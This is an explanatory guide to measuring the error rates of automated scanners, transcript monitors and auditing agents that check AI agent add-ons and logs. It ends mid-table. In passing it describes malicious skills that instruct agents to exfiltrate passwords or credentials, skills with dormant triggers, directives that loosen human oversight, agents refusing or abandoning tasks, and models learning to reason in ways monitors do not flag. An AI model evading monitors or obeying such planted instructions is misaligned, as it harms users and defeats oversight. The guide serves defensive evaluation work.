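# How to check the automated auditors that monitor AI systems at scale

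## What automated auditors do and how their errors are measured

An automated auditor is software that inspects AI systems, or records of their actions, and reports problems. Much of this work concerns AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps, choosing each step themselves and acting through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents load add-ons written by strangers and produce records too long for anyone to read in full, so companies, evaluators and the operators of add-on catalogues use automated auditors to inspect both. Auditors also make mistakes, and people measure how many by running them on cases where someone has already established the right answer.

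An automated auditor usually does something narrower than a full audit, such as looking for one sort of problem in one sort of material. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites a definition of an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. The three main kinds of automated auditor are scanners, monitors and auditing agents, which differ in their inputs and outputs.

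### Scanners of published add-ons

A scanner inspects add-ons before or while people use them. One common add-on is the agent skill, which the website of the Agent Skills open standard describes as a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The file holds a name, a description and written instructions, and the folder sometimes includes scripts. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled scripts it needs. A skill can therefore do harm without containing any scripts, because a sentence that tells the agent to copy a password file to an outside address may be enough.

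Another common add-on is the MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard created by Anthropic. The official Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) uses a weather service as an example. The application gets a list of tools from the server, with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and passes it to the language model. If the model calls the weather tool for San Francisco, the application sends the call to the server and adds the result to the model's conversation. The server may run on the user's machine or somebody else's, and its list of tools can change while it is in use.

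People find skills and servers through registries, which are public catalogues. InfoQ's *Introducing MCP Registry* (2025) covered the preview of an official registry for MCP servers, a machine-readable list that applications can search and install from. Organisations can also run their own narrower catalogues. For example, Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* describes catalogues that list only servers a company has approved, or that add ratings and security audits to each entry.

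A scanner reads the published content of an add-on and assigns it a label such as "suspicious" or "malicious". ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows the results of three scanners on its listings. One uses a language model, another does static analysis, which examines the files without running them, and the third is VirusTotal, which collects results from many security companies' engines. Human readers could hardly keep up with this registry. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that it had nearly doubled in 91 days, to 65,175 listings, and that 77.86% of them had neither a star nor a comment from any user.

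### Monitors of agent transcripts

A monitor inspects a transcript, which is the record of what an agent read, reasoned and did during a task. A transcript typically contains the user's instructions, the model's replies, its written reasoning where the developer keeps it, and every tool call with its output. The monitor returns a flag, a category or a score, often with an explanation and a pointer to the passage that prompted it. It can run during the task or afterward.

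*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the volume of logs with a test in which an agent attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each, producing 400 transcripts. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If every attempt had reached that limit, the transcripts would have totaled a billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50,000 hours to read them. The paper uses "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, so the term also covers monitors.

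The same test shows why monitors are rarely simple keyword searches. The team suspected that agents were refusing some of the challenges, and searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different words. The team then built an LLM judge, a language model that labels text against written criteria, and gave it four categories, from an earnest attempt at the task to a persistent refusal. But according to Dubois and colleagues, LLM judges sometimes continue the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, and sometimes report content that it does not contain, which is a reason to make them cite the passage they rely on.

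METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third parties and governments already run monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system that reviews the sessions of the AI developer's own coding agents after they end and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the company had in place by October: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Each added layer can discard a true alarm raised by the layer before it, so measuring one layer's error rate does not give the error rate of the whole system.

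### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI agent that investigates a model or examines a body of evidence, then writes a report. It works over many steps. For example, it might question the model, form a suspicion from an odd answer, set up a situation to test that suspicion, and then decide whether the result belongs in the report. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's three ways of measuring alignment as fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. Auditing agents can do adversarial auditing.

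How much such an agent can find depends partly on its access. Diakopoulos treats the ability to send inputs to a model and observe the outputs as the minimum for an audit, and notes that access to the model's parameters, training procedures and source code can widen what the audit covers. Reports are also harder to grade than a scanner's labels, which are right or wrong once somebody has settled what the skill does. Before counting errors, people checking a report must decide which sentences count as findings and which known fact each finding matches.

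### The four error measures

To test any of these auditors, testers need a reference standard, the set of labels they treat as correct. They run the auditor on the labeled items and compare its results with the labels. For example, if 100 of 1,000 items are harmful, a detector might flag 80 of the harmful items and 45 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
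| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that the detector leaves unflagged: 855 / 900 = 95%. The false-positive rate is the remaining 5%.
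- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 / 125 = 64%.

It may seem odd that a detector with 95% specificity is wrong in more than a third of its flags. The reason is that harmless items outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so 5% of the harmless group is still 45 items. The relation between the measures is

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

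With the numbers above, precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If the testers had built a set with 500 harmful and 500 harmless items, as is convenient for a benchmark, the same detector would flag 400 of the harmful items and 25 of the harmless ones, and its precision would be 94%. The increase comes entirely from the higher share of harmful items, so a precision figure means little without the prevalence.

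Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is even easier to misread. It is 93.5% here, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Sensitivity alone can also mislead, since a program that flagged everything would score 100%. Many detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also causes more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe a detector that someone could run only if both are measured at the same threshold.

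A team can calculate precision by reviewing only the 125 flags, but to calculate sensitivity it also needs to know about the 20 harmful items the detector missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewing a sample of the cases that the detector did not flag. The uncertainty of the estimate also depends on the sample size. If the 100 harmful items are a random sample of a larger population, a sensitivity of 80% in the test is compatible with a true value from about 71% to 87%.

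### Why a flag is a measurement and not a verdict

Before the detector in the table runs, an item has a 10% chance of being harmful. A flag raises that to 64%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.3% (20 of 875). Neither result shows for certain whether the item is harmful, and whether a 64% chance justifies removing a skill or stopping an agent depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. If nobody has measured the error rates, these probabilities can't be calculated. Xiong and Zhang call a scanner's status in that situation "the output of an instrument with unknown error rates".

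The labels are often more tentative than a warning badge suggests. Among the ClawHub skills that all three scanners covered, the scanner based on a language model marked 22,862 as suspicious and only one as malicious. Counting all of these as malicious would misreport the scanner's output.

Agreement between detectors, which operators sometimes cite as a sign of accuracy, can be very high simply because both leave most items unflagged. If two detectors each flag ten items out of 1,000, and they flag none of the same items, they still agree on the other 980, or 98%. Agreement is better evidence when the detectors make their mistakes independently. Two independent detectors with 80% sensitivity would both miss only 4% of harmful items, but two that always miss the same items would both miss 20%. Detectors built on similar language models may well be closer to the second case.

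Xiong and Zhang tested unanimous results directly. Two reviewers labelled a sample of ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' reports, then settled their disagreements. Among skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, the reviewers judged that 24.16% deserved a flag, after weighting the sample to match the pool it was drawn from. That pool held only 276 skills, and a reviewer's flag meant a concern that warranted human review, not proof of malice, so the figure should not be applied to the whole registry. Even so, it is about ten times the 2.3% that remains after screening by the detector in the table.

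Wide deployment is even weaker evidence of accuracy. In the same study, 99.51% of ClawHub listings had at least one automated review status, which shows that the software ran but not whether its reviews were correct.

### How a validation can fail

Even a careful comparison with a reference standard can give the wrong answer for several reasons, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

The labels may be wrong. Suppose the reviewers who labelled the 1,000 items overlooked 20 harmful ones, and the detector missed them too. The reported sensitivity would still be 80%, but the true value would be 80 out of 120, or 67%. A score can also mislead if the definition behind the labels is too narrow. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal judge and tested it against one researcher's labels. It scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and precision. When they reviewed the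 results, they noticed that some models gave up and declared the challenge unsolvable, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this behavior. The original score had measured agreement with the narrower definition.

A test may leave out some kinds of cases. Validating a detector on readable English text does not measure its error rate on files it cannot open, code that a skill downloads later, or kinds of harm the reviewers had no category for. Counting such cases as clean hides the fact that they were never tested.

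The error rates may be out of date, because either the detector or the material it checks may have changed since the test. Dubois and colleagues say that the whole set-up needs validating again if the detector's operator replaces the underlying model. When a registry doubles in a quarter, half of its contents did not exist at the time of the earlier test.

The audited party may adapt to avoid detection. Someone who writes a malicious skill can revise it until the scanner passes it, and a model whose training penalises flagged reasoning may learn to reason in ways the monitor does not flag. In both cases, the sensitivity measured on older examples overstates what the detector will catch. OpenAI treats monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a design problem in its own right.

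Finally, whoever runs the audit may have reasons to report favourably. Diakopoulos warns that conflicts of interest can compromise the information an audit produces, and suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" might be a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own product. LLM judges also sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so a developer that uses one of its models to grade another may get an overly favourable result even if nobody intended it.

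## Building a reference standard from human judgement

When two scanners disagree about a skill, either one of them is wrong or they are looking for different things, and their results alone don't show which. In Xiong and Zhang's data, all three ClawHub scanners returned a usable result for 61,990 skills. For 23,702 of these, at least one scanner flagged the skill while another passed it. The scanner based on a language model alone flagged 15,874 skills, and all three flagged only 446. To measure how often each scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang needed a reference standard, which they built from human labels in several steps.

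### Defining the condition

Labellers first need a written rule for what counts as a positive case. Under Xiong and Zhang's codebook, labellers were to flag a skill if it showed a definite concern that warranted human review, for example about privacy, integrity or money. Being able to do something sensitive was not enough, so a backup skill that reads private files could pass if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate. Labellers could also answer "insufficient evidence" when the files were unreadable or could not support a judgement. Without that option, labellers have to guess in such cases, and their guesses are treated as correct answers in the reference standard.

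The unit that people label also affects which errors a reference standard can reveal. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested whether scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA could identify individual directives within a skill that loosen human oversight of the agent. Of 400 labelled units, 61 loosened oversight. In most configurations, 23% to 29% of the scanners' flags fell on directives that tighten oversight, so the scanners had mistaken guardrails for risks. Labels for whole skills could have hidden this error, because a scanner that flagged a guardrail in a harmful skill would have received credit for a correct detection.

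### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases

A human label can be used to test a scanner only if the labeller and the scanner examined the same files. Xiong and Zhang therefore kept a skill only if it matched exactly one entry in an archive of skill files frozen on 20 March 2026. The archived version also had to be the skill's latest version in June, and every file had to match in size and in cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. This left 276 skills. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154.

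They then divided this pool into ten groups. Seven held the flagged skills, one for each possible combination of scanners that flagged them. The other three held the unflagged skills, sorted by how much evidence of privileged access, such as shell commands or network connections, their text contained. They drew 180 skills at random from these groups, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one from every group so that rare combinations would be included.

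### Labelling blind and settling disagreements

Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labelled all 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. An annotator who knows that a scanner marked a skill as suspicious may search it harder or agree with the scanner when unsure. Either response makes the scanner look more accurate than it is.

The annotators also worked separately at first. If they had discussed each case from the start, one might have followed the other, and nobody could have seen which cases were hard. Afterwards, they compared their decisions, reasons and evidence and settled their differences, a step known as adjudication. The final labels were 69 "flag" and 111 "do not flag".

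Researchers often report the agreement before adjudication as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It would be slightly below 0 for the two detectors described earlier, which agreed on 98% of items but never flagged the same one. Xiong and Zhang's paper gives no agreement figure for the first round of labelling, so readers can't tell how many of the 180 labels were close calls, where a scanner's "error" might be a defensible judgement.

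### Weighting the sample back to its pool

If labellers check a larger share of some groups than of others, raw counts from the sample give the wrong error rates. Suppose a scanner flags 40 skills in a pool and passes 400. Labellers check all 40 flagged skills and find 30 harmful, then check 40 of the passed skills and find 4 harmful. By raw counts, the scanner caught 30 of 34 harmful skills, or 88%. But each labelled skill from the passed group has an inclusion weight of ten, meaning that it stands for ten skills in the pool. The scanner therefore probably missed about 40 harmful skills, and its sensitivity is 30 out of 70, or 43%.

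In the ClawHub study, the weights make less difference overall because Xiong and Zhang sampled about 65% of both the flagged and the unflagged skills. The weights mainly correct for the rare combinations. The weighted results below are rounded to one decimal place and include 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% (52.9 to 70.2) | 81.3% (76.1 to 86.7) | 67.4% (56.1 to 78.2) |
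| Static analysis | 21.7% (16.5 to 27.3) | 95.4% (92.0 to 98.6) | 74.8% (57.3 to 91.9) |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% (19.4 to 31.1) | 84.5% (81.0 to 87.7) | 50.7% (38.9 to 62.6) |

The static scanner raised few false alarms but missed nearly four in five of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged. The language-model scanner found the most but raised more false alarms. The table doesn't show which of the two has better precision, since their intervals overlap.

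Combining the scanners would catch only slightly more of the skills that reviewers would flag. After weighting, reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37. Solving the precision formula for prevalence, with any row of the table, shows that about 39% of the pool, or 107 skills, met the reviewers' condition. The three scanners together therefore caught about 70 of the 107. Flagging a skill whenever any scanner flags it would raise sensitivity from 61% for the language-model scanner alone to about 65%, but would lower specificity from 81% to about 69%.

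### Why a majority vote is not ground truth

A majority vote of the scanners can miss most of the skills that deserve a flag, so it is a poor substitute for human labels, although it would be much cheaper. In the ClawHub figures, the three scanners' sensitivities add up to 108%, but the scanners together caught only 65% of the skills that deserved a flag. The 43-point difference comes from skills that more than one scanner caught. A majority vote counts only those skills, so its sensitivity can't be higher than about 43%, well below that of the best single scanner.

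A vote among scanners measures their agreement, and they can agree or disagree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. Scanners that didn't read the part of a skill containing the problem will outvote the only one that did, and two scanners with the same blind spot will outvote one without it.

The measured share of harmful skills also depends heavily on the voting rule. In *Malicious Or Not*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills listed on the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 31% of the skills, at least two flagged 8.7%, at least three 2.7%, and all five 0.12%. These counts don't show which rule comes closest to the true share of harmful skills, so someone has to examine the skills by other means to find out.

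### How far the ClawHub rates reach

The 276 eligible skills are 0.4% of those that all three scanners covered, and they are far from a random selection. A skill had to exist by 20 March and remain unchanged until the June snapshot. More than half of the June listings were too new to qualify. The pool also leaves out established skills that were changed after that date, although a harmful change to such a skill is one of the most important things for a registry to catch. The intervals in the table cover only the sampling error from drawing 180 skills from the 276, not errors in the labels or differences between the pool and the registry.

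Another limit is that the condition, "warrants human review", covers poor disclosure and excessive access as well as malice. VirusTotal compares files with known malware and checks the reputation of addresses, and was not built to find poor disclosure or excessive access. Its sensitivity of 25% shows operators that it couldn't replace reviewers, but is weak evidence of how well it detects malware.

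Even labels that mean "malicious" can be a poor match for what a malware scanner detects. *AgentTrap* (2026) used 91 malicious and 50 benign test skills. VirusTotal flagged none of them, while a language-model judge built for the same study flagged 80 of the malicious skills and 2 of the benign ones. A newly written skill whose attack consists of plain English instructions contains very little that a malware engine can recognise.

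The same product can also score very differently against different reference sets. In *AgentTrap*, Cisco's static scanner flagged 26 of the 91 malicious skills (29%) and 5 of the 50 benign ones (10%). In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills (91%) and 33 of 60 benign ones (55%). Some of the gap may come from the threshold, since the second study converted alert counts to yes-or-no results using a cut-off chosen on separate development data. The skills also differed. Anyone who quotes a sensitivity for this scanner therefore needs to name the test set and the threshold.

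### Using the registry's own verdict

Human labels are slow to produce, so researchers also use labels from other sources, such as the registry's final decision. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, released data on 67,453 skills from a 31 May snapshot in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Each skill has a verdict from ClawScan, ClawHub's automated review, and results from VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and declared capabilities.

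The ClawScan verdict can't serve as an independent check on these scanners, because ClawScan receives their results as input. A language model produces the verdict from those results and the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. A scanner can therefore agree with the verdict simply because its own result influenced it. For instance, VirusTotal was positive for 72.8% of the skills that ClawScan labelled malicious. We can't treat that figure as VirusTotal's sensitivity, because we don't know how many of those skills ClawScan would have labelled malicious without VirusTotal's result.

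The dependence is only partial. For 24.3% of the malicious verdicts, no scanner was positive, and SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the skills that ClawScan called clean. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that SkillSpector and ClawScan both rely on language models and may share biases, which is another source of circularity. They call the verdicts a "silver standard" and ask others not to treat them as ground truth. Their data includes skills that people had verified as malicious, but they withheld those labels from the first release. They propose a later set of human labels focused on disputed cases.

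The data can support a study of disagreement between scanners, which needs no correct answers. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Kappa between pairs of scanners ranged from 0.045 to 0.082, barely above chance. These figures rule out using one scanner as the answer key for another, but they don't mean that the scanners are bad, since each examines different material.

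### Observing what a skill does

Running a skill and recording its behaviour gives much stronger evidence of malice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. They searched the code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait, logged its network traffic, system calls and file access, and found warning signs in 762 skills. Two of the researchers independently compared what each of the 762 claimed to do with what it did, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

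A confirmed case here usually rests on an observed act, such as sending the bait credentials to an outside server. That makes false accusations unlikely, but the method misses many malicious skills. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waits for a particular date or command would seem harmless. Two researchers checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates that the process had not confirmed, with a kappa of 0.87. They found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, 4.9% were legitimate security tools and 1.9% were missed attacks. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the 157 confirmed cases as a lower bound. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so the number of attacks the pattern search missed is unknown.

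Another weakness of the 157 as a test set is that a single actor made 54.1% of them from one template, copying the branding of different companies. A scanner that recognised only this template would have a sensitivity of 54%.

Liu and colleagues also report that registry maintainers removed the skills they had flagged. This offers some support, but the maintainers were not blind reviewers because they acted after receiving an accusation. Decisions that people make without seeing an auditor's findings are better evidence. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) rank such decisions as the strongest evidence, above purpose-built answer keys and their own reviewers' checks. Their agent, which looks for faulty tasks in AI benchmarks, found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of one benchmark had independently set out to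 fix. They also reviewed a sample of the agent's own findings, which measures its precision but can't show what it missed.

### Judging a skill by its surroundings

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners flag many harmless skills because they read each skill in isolation. A skill that runs network scans looks alarming on its own but ordinary inside a project for network administrators. They randomly sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged, and examined 2,887 pairs of a skill and the GitHub repository that held it. A language model judged whether the repository's documentation and code fitted the skill. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, involved a repository that looked suspicious and was not a security tool.

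Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that most of the flags were false positives. Their evidence makes this plausible for many skills but does not establish it, because they labelled the repositories rather than the skills themselves. An attacker can put a harmful skill in a respectable-looking project. Liu and colleagues found one that copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly but added three lines that called a script to upload the user's files to an outside server. A check of whether the skill fits its repository could easily pass it.

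The human validation was also small. Two researchers reviewed 18 repositories and judged all of them benign. If 15% of repositories were truly suspicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Because the researchers found none that were malicious, the validation also could not test whether the method recognises malicious repositories.

### How the definition moves the share of bad skills

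Each of these sources of labels comes with its own definition of a bad skill, and the reported share depends heavily on that definition.

| What counts as bad | Cases examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by ClawHub's own checks, as Holzbauer and colleagues report | ClawHub skills, March 2026 | 46.8% |
| Warrants human review (Xiong and Zhang) | 276 eligible ClawHub skills | about 39% |
| ClawScan verdict of suspicious or malicious (Koc and colleagues) | 67,453 ClawHub skills | 38.1% |
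| ClawScan verdict of malicious | the same 67,453 | 0.3% |
| Matches a suspicious pattern (Liu and colleagues) | 98,380 skills from two other registries | 4.4% |
| Malicious behaviour confirmed | the same 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Sits in a suspicious repository (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 2,887 pairs already flagged by two scanners | 0.52% |

Leaving out the "suspicious" category cuts the share in the ClawScan data by a factor of about 125, though the skills and the scanner stay the same. The 0.52% in the last row is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it can't be compared with shares of a whole registry.

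The similar figures of 39% and 38.1% don't confirm each other. They come from different sets of skills, and two methods can flag the same share of items while flagging mostly different ones. Correcting a flag rate for a scanner's known errors requires a further calculation, and the correction works only for the condition the labellers used.

"Malicious" also needs a definition. ClawScan labelled a browser automation skill malicious that openly promotes getting around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The skill may do exactly what its user wants, but the registry can still have good reason to refuse it. Liu and colleagues' definition centres on acts such as stealing credentials, hiding functions or manipulating the agent. If a test set mixed the two kinds of label, a scanner that consistently followed either definition would be marked wrong on some skills.

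### Combining labelled datasets

Researchers face this problem when they merge datasets to get more cases. For *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 13 public sources, 11 of which supplied usable malicious skills. Removing duplicates reduced the malicious records from 8,414 to 7,539. The team excluded 34 skills because sources disagreed on whether the same content was malicious or benign. They also did not count a skill as malicious just because a source called it suspicious or a scanner had flagged it, or as benign just because a scanner had passed it. Under this rule, only 2,251 of the 48,217 candidate benign skills had strong enough evidence.

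The final benchmark has 9,740 skills, 77% of them malicious. Three text classifiers were trained on part of it and tested on the rest. With a random split, they scored between 0.882 and 0.932 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. When the test skills came from sources absent from the training data, the scores fell to between 0.653 and 0.665. The best classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from new sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. The classifiers had probably learned, in part, what each source's skills look like, which raises scores under a random split because every source appears in both the training and test data.

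Smaller collections also shrink when they are cleaned. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) started with 257 malicious records from two datasets and had 117 left after removing duplicates and skills that were no longer accessible. The team checked each sample by hand and added 117 benign skills. Precision measured on this balanced set would not hold in a registry where malicious skills are rare.

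Benchmark makers sometimes test their own scanner on their own labels. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduced SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 marketplace skills. It reported that its own scanner, run with the strongest language models, reached an F1 above 0.98 under a loose scoring rule. The labels and the scanner may well reflect the same team's idea of a threat, so a test on another team's labels would be more informative.

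### When a revised detector needs a new test

A reference standard also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers look at a detector's mistakes on a test set and change the detector to fix them, its next score on that set partly measures how well they fixed those particular cases. They need cases they haven't already examined to estimate the detector's error rate on new ones.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, a program that looks for AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. Canale and Soulis tested it on 12 synthetic agents, 9 harmless workloads and a few other cases. The first version flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited a setting that points programs to an AI service, so they changed the rule to require an actual connection. The revised version then missed all four agents whose AI provider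 shares its network addresses with unrelated services. They traced this to the way Windows stores address lookups and fixed it in a third version.

That version detected all 12 agents in most of its runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. But Canale and Soulis say that the five cases behind the two fixes "are no longer held-out tests". Without them, 8 agents and 8 harmless workloads remain. Even if those 8 workloads were a random sample of what runs on office computers, zero false alarms among them would still allow a false-positive rate of up to about 31%.

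Developers can avoid much of this by dividing the labelled cases before they start. They tune the detector on one part and hold out the other until the rules and thresholds are final. *The Devil Wears Markdown* fixed its cut-offs this way, and *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* compared its detector with the Cisco and NVIDIA scanners only on the 400 held-out units. Once developers change the detector in response to its errors on the held-out cases, those cases become development data too, and the next version needs newly labelled cases for testing.

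## Estimating true prevalence from an imperfect detector

An operator who knows a detector's error rates can use them to estimate how many items in a whole registry are harmful. The share of items the detector flags is a poor estimate by itself, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for disease, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that researchers now apply to scanners and LLM judges.

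### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Every flag is either a true positive or a false positive, so the share of items flagged is

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the estimator by solving this equation for prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

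Suppose the detector from the first section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, scans 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 800 of the harmful items and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 5,750 in total. The flag rate is 5.75%, almost six times the true prevalence of 1%. The correction gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, which is 1%.

A flag rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that false alarms and missed cases cancel out when the prevalence equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For this detector, that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. If 40% of the items were harmful, the detector would flag only 35%.

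The correction estimates a total and can't show which of the 5,750 flags are right, but the detector doesn't have to be right about most individual cases. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which estimates how many crash records involve animals, credits George Forman's 2008 work with bringing this adjustment to machine learning. Forman found that it could estimate prevalence reliably even when positives were rare and the classifier was often wrong about individual records.

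The correction needs accurate error rates. If an analyst assumes a specificity of 94% in the example, the estimate becomes −0.3%, and with 96% it becomes 2.3%. The first estimate is negative because a specificity of 94% implies about 6,000 false alarms among 100,000 mostly harmless items, which is more than the total number of flags the detector raised.

Analysts often replace a negative prevalence estimate with zero, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that the true prevalence is zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar. Its measured specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. That specificity came from 94 pairs, with three errors, which is compatible with a false-positive rate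 from about 1% to 9%.

### How the labelled sample limits precision

The interval around a corrected estimate has to allow for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the flag rate. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, written here for harmful items:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

F is the flag rate, P the corrected prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The detector scanned n items, and people labelled m₀ harmless items and m₁ harmful items to measure its error rates. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance, although Lee and colleagues adjust it for small samples.

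With 900 harmless and 100 harmful items in the labelled sample, the estimated prevalence is 1% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. Although the operator has scanned 100,000 items, it can conclude only that between 0% and 2.9% of them are harmful. Scanning more items would hardly help, because about 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the detector's specificity. Reducing the margin to 0.5 percentage points would take roughly 16,000 labelled harmless items.

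Labelling equal numbers of harmful and harmless items is therefore wasteful when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten of each kind, and using its error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. By the variance formula, the best split in this example is about 54 harmless items for every harmful one. To follow such a plan, an operator needs a way to get items that are likely to be harmless or likely to be harmful before labelling them.

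The same uncertainty matters when an operator only wants to know whether prevalence is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers that rate to allow for errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity. If the limit is 2%, the example detector should flag 6.5% of items when prevalence is exactly at the limit. With 1,000 labelled items and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a registry at the limit, the formula lowers the passing mark to about 5.3%. The observed 5.75% therefore fails, even though the true prevalence is only 1%. If the operator knew the error rates exactly, the passing mark would be about 6.4% and the registry would pass. The paper calls the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap".

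### When the denominator approaches zero

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the detector's flag rate on harmful items minus its flag rate on harmless ones. A J of 1 means a perfect detector. When J is zero, the detector flags both groups equally often, so its overall flag rate would be the same whether 1% or 90% of the items were harmful.

Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. For the scanners on ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang's error rates give a J of 0.42 for the language-model scanner, 0.17 for static analysis and 0.10 for VirusTotal. At the 39% prevalence estimated for their pool, an error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity shifts the corrected prevalence by about 1.4 points for the language-model scanner and about 6 points for VirusTotal. The intervals they report for specificity extend several points in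 each direction, so VirusTotal's flag rate would be nearly useless for estimating how many skills deserve review.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Analysts draw a random sample from the items they want to know about and have people label it. They then compare the detector's flag rate in that sample with the true share of harmful items, and subtract the difference from the flag rate among the remaining items.

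Suppose people label 1,000 of the 100,000 items and find 10 harmful ones. The detector flagged 8 of those 10, along with 50 harmless items. Its flag rate in the sample is 5.8% and the true share is 1%, so it overstates prevalence by 4.8 points. It flagged 5.75% of the other 99,000 items, and subtracting 4.8 points gives an estimated prevalence of 0.95%.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the share of harmful items in the labelled sample and uses the detector only to adjust it:

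estimate = labelled share + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the sample).

If the sample has a smaller share of flagged items than the rest of the population, it probably has too few harmful ones too, and the adjustment raises the estimate. The weight λ sets the size of the adjustment, where 1 gives ordinary PPI and 0 leaves the detector out of the estimate. Analysts choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. Here that λ is only about 0.14, because most flags are false alarms.

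The same 1,000 labels give the following results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
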